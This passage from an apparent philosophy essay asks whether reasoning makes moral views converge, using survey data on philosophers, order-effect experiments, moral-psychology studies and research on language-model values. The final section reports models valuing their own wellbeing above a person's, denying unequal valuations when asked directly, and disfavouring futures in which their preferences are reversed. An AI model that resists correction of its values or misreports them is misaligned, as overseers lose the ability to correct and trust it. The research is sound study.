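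Billionaires' giving suggests that people don't become impartial just because they can afford to. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they would earn $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Wealth might still make people more generous, because someone who has everything he wants for himself may spend the rest on others, and current giving is only weak evidence about a much richer future.

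Some philosophers who reject objective moral truth define the right act as the one that an idealised version of oneself would prefer, and still hope that people would agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how to choose the idealising process. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much weight to give simplicity compared with their first intuitions, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. If each person decides these things for herself, people will probably reach different conclusions. If only one process is correct, there is an objective standard, and someone who doubts objective moral truths has just as much reason to doubt this.

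Smith faces the same choice, because he relies on "correct deliberation" to bring everyone to the same desires. An account of correct deliberation loose enough for every reasoner to accept permits the different outcomes that Hubin describes. A stricter account could exclude Caligula, but Smith would then have to explain what mistake Caligula makes without assuming that suffering is a bad thing to want.

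## What happens when people and language models reason about morality

Researchers can't test Smith's prediction directly because they have no fully rational agents to study. They can study whether people who reason more carefully have more similar moral views. They have also begun to compare the values of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) as these models become more capable.

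### What trained philosophers believe

If careful argument led people to one morality, professional philosophers should be closer to it than most people. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the full results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, mostly in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one, and some gave other answers.

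| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there moral truths? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Divert the trolley, killing one to save five? | Divert 63%, don't 13% |
| Push a man off the footbridge to save five? | Push 22%, don't 56% |
| What makes a life go well? | Several objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, good experiences 13% |

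Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do, and deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, so at most about a third of these philosophers accept it. Hare's view that what matters is satisfying preferences is also unpopular, as is Singer's later view that what matters is happiness.

Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. About 82% think early abortion is permissible, and 75% think capital punishment is impermissible. Parfit might have taken this as a sign that people can reach the same moral conclusions by different routes, but it may partly reflect the profession's politics, since 53% favour socialism and only 30% favour capitalism. Specialising in ethics makes little difference to views about eating animals. About 45% of all respondents accept or lean towards vegetarianism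 or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics.

Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers that the same people gave in 2009 and 2020. Most answers gained or lost less than 2 percentage points relative to the alternatives. Consequentialism lost 4 points and virtue ethics gained 4.4. The largest swing, 5.9 points, was towards *not* diverting the trolley. These philosophers did not move noticeably closer to utilitarianism over eleven more years of thought.

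Philosophers have a professional reason to disagree, since it is hard to publish a paper defending what everybody already believes. They are also far from fully informed and free of bias. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that ideal reasoners would disagree, but it does weaken Smith's case, which relied on moral argument tending to produce agreement. Most of the philosophers would not be surprised by lasting disagreement, as 70% think that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

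### The order of the cases

Some moral disagreement might persist because even trained philosophers are swayed by things that shouldn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which principles they accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. Among philosophers who judged the diverted trolley case before the footbridge case, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged the footbridge case first.

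Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was the usual version, in which someone diverts the trolley. In the other, someone stops a runaway boxcar either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping a person through a trapdoor.

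People who saw the diversion first rated it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect, and it was about as large among philosophers as among other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both cases the same when the diversion came first, and 56% did when it came second.

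Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. It also affected the answers of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases.

Wording also affected people's choices. Participants read about a disease or a nuclear accident and chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would "be saved", and 79% chose it when equivalent options described how many would "die". One psychologist has suggested people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the shift more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and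 Cushman doubt this, because the effect should then have been smaller among experts who knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

They did not replicate their earlier finding about double effect. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the diversion case came first and 62% when it came second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that order affects judgments about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles people endorse.

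These experiments show that philosophers are a poor substitute for ideal reasoners, who would presumably reach the same verdict whichever order the cases came in. The experiments therefore can't show what ideal reasoners would conclude. Hare could cite the results against anyone who tests moral theories by intuitions about cases. The results also make the problem of Ann and Ben worse for people who use reflective equilibrium, because the order in which two people consider the same cases may change their intuitions as well as the principles they build on them.

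### Reflection and the greater good

Joshua Greene attributes people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge to quick emotional reactions. He argues that slower deliberation favours saving the greater number, so his dual-process theory predicts that better reasoners will be more utilitarian about such cases.

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies that tested the prediction, with samples of 50 to 1,127 people. Some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though most people first think of 10. Others answered questions about how much they enjoy thinking hard, or judged whether arguments with unwelcome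 conclusions were valid.

In the first two studies, which used ordinary dilemmas, better reasoners were on average slightly more likely to accept the harm. But a statistical comparison favoured no link by about 2.5 to 1, which is too weak to settle the question. Ordinary dilemmas also can't distinguish someone who wants to save more lives from someone who doesn't much mind killing.

Later studies separated these motives by pairing dilemmas. In one pair, scientists sacrifice animals either to discover a life-saving drug or to develop a cosmetic. Suppose Priya rejects the harm in 90% of the pointless cases but only 40% of the useful ones. In the standard version of this method, her utilitarian score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her harm-avoidance score is her rejection rate in the useful cases divided by one minus her utilitarian score, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Quentin rejects the harm in 30%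 of the pointless cases and 20% of the useful ones. His utilitarian score is only 0.1 and his harm-avoidance score is about 0.22, so he accepts more useful harm than Priya mostly because he minds harm less.

With this method, Patil and colleagues found that better or more deliberate reasoners had higher utilitarian scores and were no less averse to harm. This is better evidence for Greene's theory than the ordinary dilemmas provide. But the finding is a correlation across people, who may also differ in education and much else. Experiments that try to change how much people deliberate, for example by rushing them or giving them numbers to remember, have had mixed results.

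PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* summarises three later experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues, in which participants answered 48 dilemmas designed to measure concern for consequences and concern for moral norms separately. Reflecting on reasons made people more sensitive to norms. If this holds up, more reflection may strengthen both the thought that one must not push the man and the thought that five lives matter more than one.

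Sacrificial dilemmas also test the wrong part of utilitarianism for deciding whether reasoning converges on an impartial morality. Psychologists distinguish willingness to harm some people for the greater good from impartial beneficence, which means helping others without giving special weight to oneself, one's family or one's friends. Patil and colleagues studied willingness to harm and did not directly measure impartial beneficence. Someone who would push a stranger off the footbridge to save five others might never consider giving up a holiday to save anyone.

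*Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning*, a preregistered study of 275 healthy older adults, came closer to the question by including conflicts over special obligations, such as a parent's duty to a child, and over how far people may favour themselves. More emotional participants gave somewhat fewer utilitarian answers, as the dual-process theory predicts, but the study also partly supported the rival view that harming and helping involve different dispositions. If they do, evidence that reflective people are more willing to sacrifice one stranger for five gives little reason to expect them to side with Sidgwick against Emma's mother.

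Even a firm link between reflection and impartiality would show only a tendency within the range of human ability. We couldn't infer from it how a far more capable reasoner would behave, just as we couldn't infer how a fifty-foot man would play basketball from the fact that taller people tend to be better at it.

### Arguments about meat

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral arguments change behavior in a study of students at the University of California, Riverside. Some classes discussed the ethics of eating meat and others the ethics of giving to charity, and the researchers then examined receipts from campus restaurants. Students who had discussed meat were more likely to say that eating factory-farmed animals is wrong, and they bought meat somewhat less often afterwards. The other students' purchases hardly changed.

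This is unusually good evidence on motivation because it relies on what students bought, not what they said they would buy. It supports the claim that moral teaching can affect conduct. It does not show which part of the teaching worked, since the students may have responded to an argument, to a vivid description of farms, or to what they thought their teachers wanted. They also heard only one side. If an equally skilful teacher had defended farming to another class, and that class had then bought more meat, both classes would have responded to teaching, but their purchases would have diverged.

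### The widening of moral concern

Over the past few centuries, many societies have extended moral concern to people and animals they once excluded. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893. We would expect such changes if Singer's escalator of reason were at work. The public debates around them were also full of arguments about consistency. Abolitionists, for example, asked why a man's colour should make it right to sell him, and defenders of slavery struggled to answer.

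Self-interest and power explain some of the same events. Some of the Wyoming legislators who gave women the vote in 1869 hoped to attract settlers. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791, and French officials freed them two years later, largely because the officials needed allies against Spain and Britain. Napoleon restored slavery in other colonies in 1802, when he thought he was strong enough to do it, although nobody had found a better argument for slavery in the meantime.

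Neither explanation fits all the facts. Britain gave up a trade that was still profitable, then spent heavily on naval patrols to stop other countries from continuing it. Greed doesn't easily explain that, though once British merchants had left the trade, they stood to gain if their rivals left too. When parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it granted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

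Animals cannot vote, strike or take up arms, so laws against cruelty to them are some of the best evidence that moral concern can spread without pressure from those who benefit. But people have greatly expanded factory farming over the same period, so these laws have spread furthest where they require people to give up the least.

The record is also weak evidence about ideal reasoners because the societies in it influenced one another. A few powerful countries adopted abolition and pressed it on others. Their agreement would be more impressive if ten isolated civilisations had each reasoned their way to it. People also tend to notice only the changes they approve of. Many societies once believed they owed a great deal to their dead ancestors, and their descendants seldom describe dropping those duties as a narrowing of moral concern.

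### Do more capable language models agree?

Many people expect intelligent machines to be moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 British people rated a person or an AI system before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased its intelligence. The instructions defined intelligence only as skill in achieving one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still expected the smarter agent to care more about helping others, avoiding harm and being fair. The increase was about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI system and 0.56 for the person. Participants rejected something close to the orthogonality thesis, but their ratings are evidence only of what they believe, not of how intelligent machines behave.

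Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the values of the models themselves. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models to choose which of two states they would prefer. They used each model's answers to estimate a utility for each state, a number that is higher the more consistently the model prefers that state to others.

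More capable models gave more coherent answers. For example, the largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models' lists of utilities are exactly proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

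This looks like the convergence that Hare and Smith hoped for, but similar training could also explain it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models become more alike because developers train them on much the same text. Two students who learn history from the same textbook will agree more as they remember more of it, including its mistakes. Many developers also train their models to give answers that human raters like, which would make the models more alike.

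Part of the trend may come from the measurement. Less capable models chose less decisively, so their estimated utilities contained more noise, which makes any two lists look less alike. Even if every model had the same underlying values, the more decisive ones would appear to agree more. The models also had to answer the standard question with only "A" or "B", so the results show what they choose, not what they would conclude after weighing arguments.

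The values on which the models agree are not obviously impartial either. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

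Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. A better reasoner would presumably notice the conflict and remove it, but it could do so either by changing its choices or by giving up its claim to treat everyone equally. It would pass the tests of coherence either way, because someone who always values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

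More capable models were also less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. The researchers do not claim that these models resist correction, but the result fits Häggström's point that an agent judges a change of ends by the ends it already has. It is not what one would expect of a reasoner looking for better values. The researchers could still change a model's values from outside. They trained one to make the choices that a simulated citizens' assembly would make, without giving it an argument for those choices, and its political bias fell, even in situations that the training had not covered.

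All these models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Myers and Everett cite studies from 2025 and 2026 by Takemoto and Zaim bin Ahmad in which more capable models tended to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it do not show the same match. If they are right, the trend reflects what developers wanted and could pay for. To test whether reasoning itself produces agreement, researchers would have to train equally capable models towards different moralities, let them examine the arguments at length, and see whether their moral views converged. A closer match with human intuitions would not show convergence on an impartial morality, because most people think that Emma's mother should save her daughter.
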